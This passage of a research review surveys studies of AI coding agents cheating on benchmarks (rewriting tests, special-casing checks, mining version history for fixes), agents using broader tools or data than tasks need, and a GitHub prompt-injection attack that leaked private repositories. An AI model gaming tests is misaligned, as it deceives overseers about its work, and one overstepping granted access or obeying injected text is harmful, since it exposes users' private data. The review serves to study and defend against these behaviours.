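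Each version had 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. When agents could read and edit the tests, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Some agents rewrote the tests. Others wrote code that detected a particular test and returned the output needed to pass it. In one case, an agent created a value that counted as equal to any text.

Zhong and colleagues then compared three levels of access to the tests. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to near zero but also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored those scores and stopped agents from changing the tests, which helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that cheated mainly by doing so. Agents could still write code that treated a particular test as a special case.

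The near-zero figure shows that hiding the tests works, but not that it made the agents more honest, because an agent that can't see an altered test can't know which wrong answer to give. The loss of honest performance makes sense, since programmers use tests to check their work and to settle details that the instructions leave open. When an agent needs the tests, read-only access seems better, provided that someone looks for special-casing afterward.

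Some changes that hid nothing from the agent also greatly reduced cheating. Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag a task for a human, which lowered GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 54% to 9% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. On a set of shorter programming problems, a stricter instruction cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%.

### Later fixes in SWE-bench's version history

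Researchers build a SWE-bench task by taking a bug that programmers have already fixed and returning the code to its state before the fix. Returning to an old commit does not delete the newer ones. According to CAISI, users of SWE-bench Verified discovered in 2025 that agents were searching the version history and finding information about later states of the code. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* describes a similar test in which an agent searched the history for the bug report's number and found the original fix with a single command.

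CAISI's review suggested that the problem was small at the time. Claude Opus 4 had viewed some later commits, but never the fix for the bug it was working on. CAISI estimated that at least 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified runs succeeded by looking up newer code.

Studies from 2026 found much larger effects. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) compared the public environments of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of 731 tasks, with versions that had the same working files and earlier history but no later commits. Jain removed the whole history and blocked nearly all internet access.

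| Study | What it removed | Model | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues | Later commits | Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% |
| Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues | Later commits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67% | 50.01% |
| Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues | Later commits | GPT-5.4 | 59.90% | 56.58% |
| Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues | Later commits | Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75% | 43.39% |
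| Jain | All history, most internet access | Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Jain | All history, most internet access | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |

The comparison by Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues is better evidence about honest performance, because the agents lost only information that a programmer working before the fix could not have had. The scores of the other ten closed models they tested changed by about one point or less, so removing later commits seems to barely lower an honest agent's score.

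Jain's larger drops may partly reflect the loss of legitimate help. *FrogNano* (2026) treats reading an earlier commit to find when a bug appeared as ordinary debugging, and Jain's agents could no longer do that. Still, Jain had a model review 731 runs of Opus 4.8 Max with normal access, and it found that the agent had looked up the fix online in 57% of them and taken it from the history in 9%. Most of the drop is therefore probably due to the agent no longer being able to copy the fix.

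Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point in Jain's study and nearly 7 in the other, even though Jain closed off more. Jain notes that such gaps depend on the prompts, and that attempts to cheat increased when the model was told to keep working without stopping. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues saw a similar effect when they told agents to consult the version history before editing. With that instruction, Qwen3.6 27B solved 66.81% of the tasks, compared with 51.40% under normal instructions and 49.68% without the later commits.

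Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, found later commits in some of the environments they used and removed them before testing agents. Deleting only the names of newer branches leaves their commits in Git's storage, where an agent can still open them. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) describes a procedure that purges the stored commits, checks that none remain, and cancels the run if any do, which happened in 12 runs. A later audit found five more runs in which agents had opened earlier commits that touched the same files as the fix. The researchers could not remove those commits without changing the task.

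Other routes to the answer need closing too. Epoch AI now removes all history after the original bug report and allows no network access, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Jain's stricter setup still let agents download software packages from approved sources. CAISI had earlier caught OpenAI's o3 installing the newest version of a package to read the corrected code.

### Agents that keep searching

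Removing an answer doesn't stop agents from looking for it. Gui gave nine models 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects. The models worked in a container with no network access, no later commits and no permission to change files. Every model except Claude Opus 4.8 still searched for the fix. They usually tried an honest solution first. When that stalled, they looked through the version history, then Git's internal storage, and finally temporary folders, installed packages and the rest of the file system. Claude Opus 4.8's only recorded search was a legitimate one about a build failure.

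Gui counts some fairly innocent commands, such as listing installed source code, among the most serious attempts, so the results may overstate how often agents were cheating. In some runs, though, the agent's reasoning shows that it was almost certainly trying to cheat. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted that it appeared to be in a benchmark and guessed where a copy of the fix might remain. The cleaned environment can itself suggest to an agent that it is in a benchmark, because a real project's history rarely stops just before a bug fix.

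Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, tested whether an instruction would reduce these attempts. They ran three models on 300 tasks after removing later commits, with and without a request to build the solution independently from the files provided. The same three models also acted as judges, deciding by majority vote whether each run contained an attempt to obtain the answer, so each model helped to judge its own runs. On the Qwen model's runs, the judges agreed with human reviewers 87.8% of the time. These are the results without network access:

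| Model | Runs with an attempt, normal prompt | Runs with an attempt, added instruction | Solved, normal prompt | Solved, added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 58.7% | 13.7% | 71.2% | 73.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 83.3% | 9.4% | 75.1% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 91.0% | 13.2% | 76.9% | 79.0% |

Disconnecting the network lowered the share of solved tasks by 9 to 13 percentage points under the normal prompt, but barely changed how often the agents tried to cheat. The instruction sharply reduced these attempts without visibly reducing performance. Ludwig and colleagues still regard it as an addition to isolation, not a replacement. Isolation is also incomplete, because restricting files cannot stop a model from reconstructing a fix it remembers from training.

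An agent that keeps searching is fairly harmless in a container that holds nothing of value. Gui points out that the same searches on a developer's own computer would reach the home directory, other repositories and stored credentials.

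## Who writes the declaration, and whether a smallest one exists

A container can keep an agent away from everything outside it, but somebody must first declare what goes inside. A declaration that is too short can make a task fail, as sometimes happened with CapScope, while a longer one gives a misled agent more to misuse. Any test of a declaration therefore has to measure both kinds of mistake. Surapani and colleagues point out that a mechanism that denies everything would score perfectly against attacks but leave the agent useless.

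At least five authors could write the declaration, and each lacks something that another knows.

| Author | What the author knows | Likely mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The task and its own plan | Overlooks access it will need, adds access it won't, or over-asks on purpose |
| A second model | The task description and the available permissions | Misjudges what the task involves, or believes a description that an attacker has altered |
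| A procedure that derives it from the user's request | Exactly what the user asked for | Can't supply what the user left out |
| The developer | The tools and the usual tasks | Allows whatever any of those tasks might need |
| The owner of the data | Which facts are sensitive | Doesn't know the task, so refuses too much or approves out of habit |

### Policies that models write for themselves

The agent is the obvious choice to write the declaration because it knows how it intends to do the work. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan et al., 2026) introduces AuthBench, a benchmark of 120 terminal tasks that tests whether models can do this well. For each task, a model receives an instruction and a terminal environment, and must write a policy that states which files the agent may read, change or run. People reviewed the correct permissions for every task. Programs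 check whether an agent can complete the task under the model's policy and whether an attack succeeds.

Frontier models often left out permissions that the task required and also granted access that was sensitive or never used. A developer therefore can't correct both kinds of mistake just by telling the model to be more generous or more cautious. Suppose an agent has to fix a time-zone bug in a scheduling program. Its policy might let it read the source code and a settings folder that contains a password, but not the time-zone data that the tests open. A more cautious policy might exclude the folder but would still omit the time-zone data.

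More time to reason didn't solve the problem. Each model became more consistent in its own kind of mistake, with some settling on broad policies that exposed sensitive files and others on narrow ones that made tasks fail. Yan and colleagues concluded that models struggle because they have to find everything the task needs and reject everything else in a single attempt. They split the work into two stages:

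1. The model simulates the task step by step and writes a policy meant to cover everything it could need.
2. It then audits each entry, checking whether the task gives a reason for it and whether it exposes anything sensitive.

This method raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to grant too little, and it made attacks less successful against every model tested. But a model can simulate only the steps it expects, so the method is less likely to help when a failing test leads to an unexpected file.

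AuthBench measures whether a model can write a good policy, but not whether it will try to. An agent that deliberately requests too much access could use the simulation stage to come up with plausible reasons for it, so someone else would have to do the audit.

### A second model that reads the task

Companies often give an agent the same standing permissions as an employee in a given role, whether or not the current task needs them. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested an alternative in which the agent has no part in writing its list of permissions. The system grants a permission only if the department's role allows it, a small model predicts from the task description that the task needs it, and no company rule forbids combining it with the task's other permissions.

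The test used 600 office tasks from a fictional company with six departments. Each task had a label giving the smallest set of permissions it needed, from a list of 15 such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Noyan trained a model with 355 million parameters on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. For comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5 did the same job after seeing six examples.

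| Model | Tasks with an unneeded permission | Tasks missing a required permission |
|---|---|---|
| Small trained model | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |

Noyan prefers the small model for security, because an unneeded permission helps an attacker, while a missing one only interrupts the work. A company that needs its agents to finish their tasks might well choose Haiku instead.

To measure the overall benefit, Noyan gave each permission one to three points according to its risk, for a total of 31. Limiting agents to their department's role removed 27.9% of the points on average, and adding the small model raised this to 84.4%. These figures overstate the benefit because they include permissions that a task needed, and 23% of tasks lost at least one. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that real use would require fewer than 10% of tasks to be missing a needed permission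 and an average precision of at least 0.90, where precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed. No setting met both conditions.

Permission to read the database accounted for a quarter of the unneeded grants. Noyan argues that a better model wouldn't fix most of the remaining errors, because a single permission covers both harmless and sensitive data. Splitting that permission by sensitivity would help more. An interface that returns only declared facts divides access even more finely, but whoever writes the declaration then has many more choices to get right.

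The model also has to rely on the task description. If an attacker has altered it, the model will grant whatever the altered task appears to need.

### Deriving the declaration from the request

When a user asks an agent to send Bob $100, the request specifies the action, the amount and the recipient. But OAuth, the usual standard for letting one application act for a user on another service, uses broader permissions such as "make transfers". A bank that grants this permission doesn't learn which amount or recipient the user intended.

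*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PAuth, a system that derives the permission from the user's request, such as "If the balance of my Citi credit card is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account."

1. The user signs the text, so the agent can't change it, and both banks receive a copy.
2. At each bank, a language model translates the text into a short program. The model has no access to outside data, so injected text on a web page can't reach it.
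3. Ordinary software extracts from the program the calls that this bank should expect, including how to calculate each value.
4. Citi reports a balance of $1,200 and signs the figure, so Chase can check where it came from.
5. Chase accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. If the agent tries to send $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user first.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, messaging, travel, office work and shopping. Their benchmark, AuthBench, is unrelated to the one of the same name by Yan and colleagues. They also tested PAuth on 634 calls that departed from the tasks, for example by changing an amount or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 and prompted the user about them. When the requests spelled out every detail, it let all 100 tasks through without prompting the user.

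With the original wording of the requests, 71 tasks went through under PAuth and 29 led to a question for the user, because the request pointed to a file or left something out. In one, the user asked the agent to add a new colleague to the "necessary channels" in a messaging app. The rewritten request specified the "general" and "random" channels. PAuth responds safely to vague requests, but the user has to answer more questions.

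An agent can avoid the question by looking up the missing detail and adding it to the request for the user to confirm. But it has to read the file before the declaration is final, and a hostile file could supply the attacker's email address. PAuth highlights the addition, but this protects the user only if they notice the wrong address. Sharma and colleagues assume users check every request carefully.

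PAuth also restricts actions much more precisely than information. In another test, the user asked to refund $10 to a friend who had just sent that amount. PAuth allowed a payment of exactly $10 to the sender of the matching transfer. But the agent looked up the ten most recent transactions to find the sender. A minimum information interface could have returned only the sender of the latest $10 transfer, or even made the refund without revealing the name.

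The services learn more too, since each one receives the full text of the request. In the two-bank example, Chase also has to see the signed Citi balance to check the calculation. Sharma and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because a service can't check whether the agent is following the request without knowing the request.

### Intent certificates

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, turn a user's request into a short-lived intent certificate. It lists the permitted kinds of action, such as reading or deleting, the records they may affect, the limits on their effects and an expiry time. Only the user's message can authorize anything, so an instruction in an attachment can't add to the certificate. The server hides tools that the certificate doesn't cover and checks each call against it. If a user asks for a summary of this month's records, the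 agent doesn't see the tool for exporting them in bulk. A certificate can narrow the permissions the operator has set but can't extend them.

Zhu and Wang had three open-weight models write certificates for 55 invented requests each. The models identified the kind of action correctly in 73–85% of cases, but the exact records or other resources in only 18–58%. The second figure matters more for an interface that limits information, because a certificate that specifies "read" but not which entries would let an assistant see all of Dana's calendar.

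They then ran complete tasks with the same models. The system accepted an action that went beyond the request in 40 of 198 trials involving attacks or ambiguous requests. All 40 actions remained drafts for a person to review, and none took effect. In 24 of them, the certificate did not properly limit an amount, so the agent could ask for more than the user had specified.

None of the 108 trials of ordinary requests finished without review. In 36, the agent produced a draft for approval, and most of the others failed because the agent sent a malformed call. Zhu and Wang also applied stricter checks to the recorded runs. These would have rejected all 40 excessive drafts but also cut the useful ones from 36 to 15. Newer models would probably send fewer malformed calls, which would make the drawbacks of the certificates themselves easier to judge.

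When a request is ambiguous, the system asks for clarification instead of defaulting to the agent's broader permissions. It splits a request with several stages into separate certificates. For example, if a user wants to see duplicate records and then delete one, the agent first receives permission to read them, then permission to delete only after the user has picked a record.

A clear request can still leave it uncertain what the agent is permitted to do. *DelegationBench* (2026) treats permission as a separate reason for an agent to ask, even when it knows every relevant fact. For example, "Find an hour with Dana on Thursday" makes the goal clear but doesn't settle whether the agent may look at the event titles in Dana's calendar.

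### Developers and data owners

A developer can write careful rules in advance without relying on a model's judgment. *AgentCap* (2026) specifies, for every tool in a benchmark, which kinds of task could use it and which of its outputs to distrust. These rules were written before the test runs and weren't changed in response to the results. But they were based on descriptions of the benchmark's tasks, and a developer releasing a general assistant won't know what every user will ask. That developer's rules have to allow for many possible tasks, as a fixed menu of registered queries does.

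One of Noyan's company rules barred any agent from both reading uploaded files and making web requests, because such an agent could send a confidential file to an outsider. Every department already had permission to read uploaded files, so when the model that reads the task was unavailable, the rule removed web access whether or not the task involved a file. It blocked 28 of the data department's 90 legitimate tasks, and none of the 28 needed an uploaded file. Noyan suggests enforcing the rule only when an agent tries to use both permissions in one task, but did not test this.

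The owner of the data knows best what is sensitive. Dana knows that the cardiology appointment is private and could set the calendar to show other people only free and busy times. That setting works for scheduling but would prevent an assistant from preparing a meeting agenda. Approving each request would be more precise, but people may stop reading the requests. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a company whose users approved 93% of the permission prompts from its coding agent. The figure doesn't show how many of those prompts deserved approval, but it gives little reason to expect those users to catch an excessive request.

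The person who approves a request may not own the data. If a colleague's assistant asks to see the titles in Dana's calendar, the colleague can click "allow" without risking anything of their own.

### Why there can be several smallest grants

Even an author who knows exactly what a task involves may be unable to name the smallest set of permissions for it. Xu (2026) formalizes the problem in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*. Let T be the set of operations the task requires, and let F be a grant, meaning a set of permissions. The grant's footprint, A(F), contains every operation that at least one of its permissions allows.

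F is sufficient for the task if T ⊆ A(F)

The footprint must include everything in T. Xu calls one grant smaller than another if its footprint lies entirely inside the other's and leaves something out. A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant is smaller.

Suppose an assistant has to read Dana's calendar, and the calendar service offers only two permissions. One lets it read and edit Dana's calendar. The other lets it read everyone's calendar but edit none. Each is sufficient and allows something the other doesn't, so both are minimal but neither is the smallest. A company worried about unwanted changes would choose the read-only permission, while one worried about privacy would choose the permission limited to Dana's calendar.

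Xu found the same pattern in the permissions that Google publishes for its services. In BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, a program can read a project's metadata with either of two permissions.

| | `bigquery` | `cloud-platform.read-only` |
|---|---|---|
| Methods it allows | 286 | 565 |
| Services it reaches | 10 | 27 |
| Methods that change something | 144 | 61 |

A method is a single operation that a program can request. The `bigquery` permission includes write access but reaches far fewer services than Google's read-only permission. Xu inferred which methods change something mainly from the type of web request, which may explain why the "read-only" permission still includes 61 methods classified as making changes.

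On Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's email, calendar and other business services, 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks had no unique minimum set of permissions. The rate depended on which of three ways was used to authorize the program, and the highest figure comes from only 24 tasks. On Google's services, 3.2% of 2,822 tasks had no unique minimum. Xu thinks this rate is lower because Google divides its permissions more finely.

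These rates describe tasks that Xu generated from the permission tables, for example by treating all the methods for one type of Google resource as a single task. Real agents may encounter such ties more or less often, because an assistant that mainly reads calendars, say, would have a very different mix of tasks.

These ties remain even after the agent has chosen between plans, such as checking Dana's calendar or writing to Dana, so they don't come from that choice.

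Systems that compute a single answer have to break these ties. MiniScope is one such system. According to *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), MiniScope automatically works out which permissions include others, so nobody has to write the policy by hand. Xu reports that it then chooses a grant by assigning costs to permissions and asks the user to approve the result. The benchmark by Yan and colleagues selects the smallest policy. FORTIS and ToolPrivBench, which test whether agents choose excessive privileges, were built to avoid ambiguous comparisons. A single answer is convenient, but it can hide a choice between risks from the person approving it. Xu recommends showing that person the alternatives.

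Risk levels don't reliably show which minimal grant to choose. Microsoft rates its permissions from 1 to 4. For the task of listing and creating certain permission grants, one minimal grant allows 11 operations and another allows 355, yet both are at level 4. Xu ranked pairs of minimal grants by four other measures: the number of operations, the number of changes, the services reached and whether they included administrative functions. At least two of these measures gave conflicting rankings for 28.7% of the Google pairs.

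The owner of a service could remove a tie by adding a permission that covers only what the competing grants have in common. In the calendar example, that permission would allow only reading Dana's calendar.

### How six models chose between grants

Xu also asked six frontier models to pick, for each of 285 Microsoft Graph tasks, the grant that gave the least additional authority. The models chose from a shuffled list of sufficient grants, some minimal and others larger than necessary.

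| Result, out of 1,708 decisions | Share |
|---|---|
| The model chose a minimal grant | 99.0% |
| It chose the grant that allowed the fewest operations | 74.1% |
| Its choice was the smallest on all four measures | 66.7% |
| Another option matched its choice on every measure and beat it on at least one | 22.1% |

A minimal grant can still be a poor choice. The 355-operation grant in Microsoft's table is minimal because it doesn't contain all 11 operations of the other grant, but few people would consider it the more cautious option. A test that only checks whether the model chose a minimal grant would score the 355-operation grant as fully correct.

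In a separate experiment, the models chose only among minimal grants. They picked the one with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time when they saw just the names, and 79.9% of the time when they also saw how many operations each grant allowed. An approval screen could show people these operation counts too.

The 99% figure is compatible with the mistakes that Yan and colleagues found because the tests were different. Xu's models chose from a list on which every option was sufficient, whereas the models in AuthBench had to work out what the task required and write the policy from scratch. Software could therefore list the sufficient grants and leave only the choice to a model or a person. To build that list, someone must already know which operations the task involves, which is the hardest part for an agent that plans as it goes.

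### From permissions to information

Xu's definitions also work for information if T contains the facts a task requires and A(F) contains everything the agent could learn from the answers it receives. Suppose an assistant only needs to know whether Dana is free at four on Thursday. One calendar tool returns the start and end times of all Thursday's entries. Another returns the full four o'clock entry, if there is one. Both are sufficient, but the first also reveals when Dana is busy during the rest of the day, and the second can reveal the details of the four o'clock entry, so neither set of facts contains the other.

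A yes-or-no answer would reveal less than either tool. Like a service owner who can add new permissions, an operator who can compute new answers can remove this kind of tie, in this case by returning only the fact that both tools reveal. Ties remain when different facts would each be enough for the task. For example, to arrange a meeting on any day, the assistant could learn about a free hour on Thursday or one on Friday, and only Dana can say which day is more private.

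The percentages for permissions don't apply to information. Reading a calendar is one operation whether it returns two entries or two hundred, so a count of operations is a poor measure of how much an agent learns. A permission with a small footprint in Microsoft's table could still give access to the most sensitive mailbox in a company.

Footprints are also harder to work out for information than for permissions. A set of permissions allows only the operations that each permission allows on its own. But facts can combine to reveal something new, as Dana's busy hours and emails can, so A(F) has to include whatever the agent could infer from those facts and everything else it knows. Google and Microsoft publish tables of the operations their permissions allow, but nobody could publish a complete table of such inferences.

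### Who decides what is necessary

For personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes the organization that determines why and how the data is used, called the controller, responsible for this decision. The controller must keep the data "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose and be able to show that it does. A company could let a model write the declaration for its scheduling assistant, but the company would still be responsible if the assistant received Dana's medical details without needing them.

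The rule depends heavily on how the controller describes the purpose. Titles are hard to justify if the purpose is to find a free hour, and much easier to justify if it is to help employees with their work in general. In 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, warned about the "purposes of an agentic AI system being too wide" and about systems with "access to personal data beyond what is necessary" (quoted in Osmond and Jego, 2026, *Mind the Gap*).

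Osmond and Jego reply that an agent reaches unnecessary data because a developer failed to restrict its access, and that regulators should look at those engineering decisions. Their argument is persuasive for tools and permissions. They go too far in saying that the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, also strictly limits an agent. Goel and Gurevych found that agents instructed to be careful can still leak information.

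Official guidance on agents also puts the burden on the people who build and run them. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority asks developers to apply least privilege to the tools each agent can use. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology recommends that organizations deploying agents grant only what a task requires and don't let agents run with administrator privileges. Google's guidance goes further, calling for permissions that change with the task and the user's current intent. None of this guidance is enforceable in the way the GDPR is.

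The GDPR has no formula for choosing between two sufficient sets of data, so the controller has to make that judgment and defend it. It also covers only personal data, which usually excludes the expected results of a software test and the time of the next log review. An operator who wants to hide these from an agent can't rely on the GDPR to decide what the agent needs to know.

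## How agents behave when they can ask for more than they need

The agent may later ask for something outside the declaration, no matter who wrote it. Such a request has at least three possible causes, and an operator would want to respond to each differently.

An agent may discover during a task that it needs information nobody declared at the start. For example, an agent fixing a time-zone bug in a scheduling program may learn only from a failed test that the fault lies in an undeclared settings file. Asking for that file isn't over-asking, because the task requires it. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists a related unsolved problem in data minimization, which is how to grant minimal privileges without burdening the user when the exact data requirements are unknown at the start.

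Another cause is a habit of using a broader tool when a narrower one would do. To check whether Dana is free at four, an agent might search her whole workspace, including email and files, even though it has a tool that reads only the calendar.

The last is an injected instruction, which leads the agent to ask for data that an attacker wants.

If an agent asks to open Dana's email, the operator can't tell from the request alone whether the meeting details are really there, the agent is being careless, or someone has misled it. An agent working against its operator could also claim it had discovered that it needed the email. To measure agents' habit of asking for more than they need, researchers therefore have to build tests in which the narrow tools are enough and nobody is attacking.

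### Requests that an attacker causes

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates how injected instructions can make an agent read more than its task requires. The security company's researchers connected an agent running Claude Opus 4 to a demonstration account on GitHub, the code-hosting site, with one public repository and several private ones. They then posted a bug report containing instructions for the agent on the public repository, where anyone can post one. When the user asked the agent to look at the public repository's open reports, it also read the private repositories and publicly posted details from them, including the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

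The software connecting the agent to GitHub worked as designed. The agent had permission to access every repository the user owned, but the user's request concerned only one. By default, the application asked the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "always allow" and stop watching. It recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session. This rule works much like a declaration, since the first repository the agent opens determines what it can read afterward. The rule would also block legitimate tasks that require comparing two repositories.

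GitHub (2025) acknowledged that public content can contain instructions that trick agents into revealing credentials, and began scanning for secrets in tool calls that involve public repositories. Such a scan can catch an access key but can miss private information that doesn't look like a key, such as a sentence about someone's salary.

A similar attack worked the following year on a newer GitHub product, Agentic Workflows, where an agent responds automatically to repository events. Levi's *GitLost* reports that an outsider could obtain data from an organization's private repositories by posting a bug report in one of its public ones. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that the flaw has no code fix. In both cases the agent could read material that the attacker couldn't, and the attacker only had to get the agent to request it. An enforced declaration covering only the public repository would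 have blocked the request.

### ToolPrivBench

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ToolPrivBench to isolate and measure agents' habit of using broader tools than they need. It has 544 scenarios, each with a user's request and six tools. Three of the tools are narrow and three are broad, meaning they use more authority, affect more records, return more data, make longer-lasting changes or bypass a safety check. Any of the six can complete the task. Two language models and then human reviewers checked this, because using a broad tool would be reasonable if the narrow ones didn't work.

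The first call to each narrow tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and a second call succeeds. Broad tools succeed on the first call. The agent has up to five turns. Yang and colleagues count it as over-privileged if it uses a broad tool before trying every narrow one.

In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enroll a student in a biology course. A small model, Qwen3-4B, first tried the tool that academic advisers use, which returned a temporary outage error with an instruction to retry. The model then switched to an administrator's tool that enrolled the student without the usual checks, although two other narrow tools were still available.

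Six of the eleven models in the main test used a broad tool too early in more than 30% of scenarios.

| Model | All 544 scenarios | The 99 data over-exposure scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 54.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 49.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | about 43% | 44.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | about 37% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 38.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 17.2% |
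| Gemini 3 Flash | about 17% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 10.1% |
| GLM-5 | about 9% | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.0% |

The figures marked "about" are weighted averages of the rates that Yang and colleagues published for each kind of risk. The last column matters most for a minimum information interface because it covers scenarios where the broad tool accesses or exposes more data than the task needs. In that column, the models range from 1 scenario in 99 to more than half. Most models were more likely to use administrator powers or skip a safety check than to take excess data.

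Agents were much more likely to use broad tools too early when tools failed. GPT-5.2 did so in 53 scenarios, immediately in 5, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark in October 2026 and removed the failures for three small models. Qwen3-8B used a broad tool in 8.1% of scenarios without failures, but used one too early in 56.6% with them.

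A minimum information interface refuses undeclared requests by design. If an agent responds to a refusal as it does to a lost connection, it could look for another route to the data each time it is refused. ToolPrivBench doesn't test this because it excludes errors such as "permission denied". In the CapScope trials, agents kept retrying refused actions, which suggests that at least some agents don't treat a refusal as final.

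### What the headline rate leaves out

Yang and colleagues stopped counting uses of a broad tool once the agent had tried all three narrow tools, even though each narrow tool would have worked on a second call. Parkinson and colleagues counted every use and found much higher rates. Kimi K2.5 used a broad tool too early in 18.0% of scenarios but at some point in 87.3%. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 5.7% and 16.0%.

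The additional cases are debatable examples of over-asking. After three different tools fail, an agent can't tell that a retry would succeed, and a person in its place might well call an administrator. But the errors were temporary and the agent had two turns left, so it could have retried before using more authority.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored near the bottom on both measures, at 1.5% and 7.9%, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each narrow tool once, then stopped and reported the failures, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the more powerful tools. Parkinson and colleagues count these as incomplete tasks. Stopping to report is close to ideal for an operator who wants to decide whether an agent gets more access, although a simple retry would have been better here.

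The rates also depend on how researchers run the test. LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 55.9% in the original test and 12.9% in the rerun, where it often called nonexistent tools after its first error. DeepSeek-v3.2 fell from 31.8% to 18.6%. Parkinson and colleagues point to differences in tool order, settings and the services running the models. The five large models they tested ranked in nearly the same order both times, so the benchmark is better at ranking those models than at estimating how often any of them will ask for more than it needs.

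### FORTIS and the choice of skills

Many agents now choose a skill before they choose a tool. A skill is a reusable document that explains how to do a kind of task, which tools to use and what its limits are. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models make both choices in email, online shopping and file management. It gave each skill and tool one of five privilege levels, which the models couldn't see.

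In the first test, a model read short descriptions of 20 skills and picked one for each of 600 requests. In the second, which had 1,543 requests, it received a suitable skill, including the full document, and picked from all the tools available in that area. The prompts didn't ask for the least privileged option.

Claude Opus 4.7 did best at choosing skills but failed on 35.5% of requests, nearly always by picking a skill with more privilege than necessary. GPT-5.5 failed on 51.2%. Choosing tools was harder, and failure rates ranged from 45.2% for Qwen 3.6-Max to 66.6% for GPT-5.4. These rates include empty or unreadable answers, which made up about a third of GPT-5.4's failures but were rare for most models.

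The models chose the wrong skill in 3.3–16.7% of cases when the request made the necessary authority fairly explicit, but in 75.3–87.3% when the wording implied a wider scope than the user needed. In the tool test, failures rose to 75.0–97.8% when the broader tool required fewer details, such as the name of a folder. This difference between tools is realistic, since a narrow calendar tool may require a person, a date and an hour, while a broad one requires only a name.

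Requests near the edge of what the skill allowed led to failures in 71.1–96.0% of cases, even though the model was given a document stating the limits. Li and colleagues conclude that models treat such limits as advice and that something outside the model has to enforce them. The same would apply to a declaration that the agent only reads.

Some of these failures are minor. In the tool test, a model fails if it picks any tool outside the smallest sufficient set, even a harmless extra at the same privilege level. When a request is ambiguous, a real user may have meant the broader reading. FORTIS also records only which tools a model selects, not how it uses them.

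GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are newer than the models in ToolPrivBench but older than the models released in autumn 2026. Parkinson and colleagues also used older models, although they ran their tests that October, so the percentages may describe current agents poorly. Newer models may still have the problem, because Li and colleagues found no steady improvement with size. Claude Opus 4.7 did better than the smaller Sonnet 4.6 in nearly every setting, but GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.4-mini in every setting.

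### Permission used and data read

ToolPrivBench measures the permission an agent uses, not the data it reads. Its tools are simulated and return prewritten messages, so an agent that picks a broad tool may receive no additional data.

*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured the data directly. Its 1,182 cases involve no attacker and use invented records, but the tools actually search those records and return the results. Before testing any model, the researchers classed an item as necessary only if the task could not be completed correctly without it. This standard is strict because it excludes items that would only help the agent check its answer.

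Some cases give the agent the same choice that a Wish List gives a caller. In one, the agent needs two laboratory results, a patient's blood glucose and a longer-term measure of it. It can name those two fields or enter an asterisk to get the whole record, which includes the patient's national identity number and home address. Other cases test whether the agent opens an unrelated file, loads months of history when it needs only today's, or reads a document marked confidential.

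All ten models took in unnecessary sensitive data, from 6.8% of cases (Llama-3.2-3B) to 52.0% (Claude Sonnet 4). Models that completed more tasks tended to take more of it, with a correlation of 0.82. But GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 and took unnecessary data in only 20.6% of cases, so a model can be capable without taking as much.

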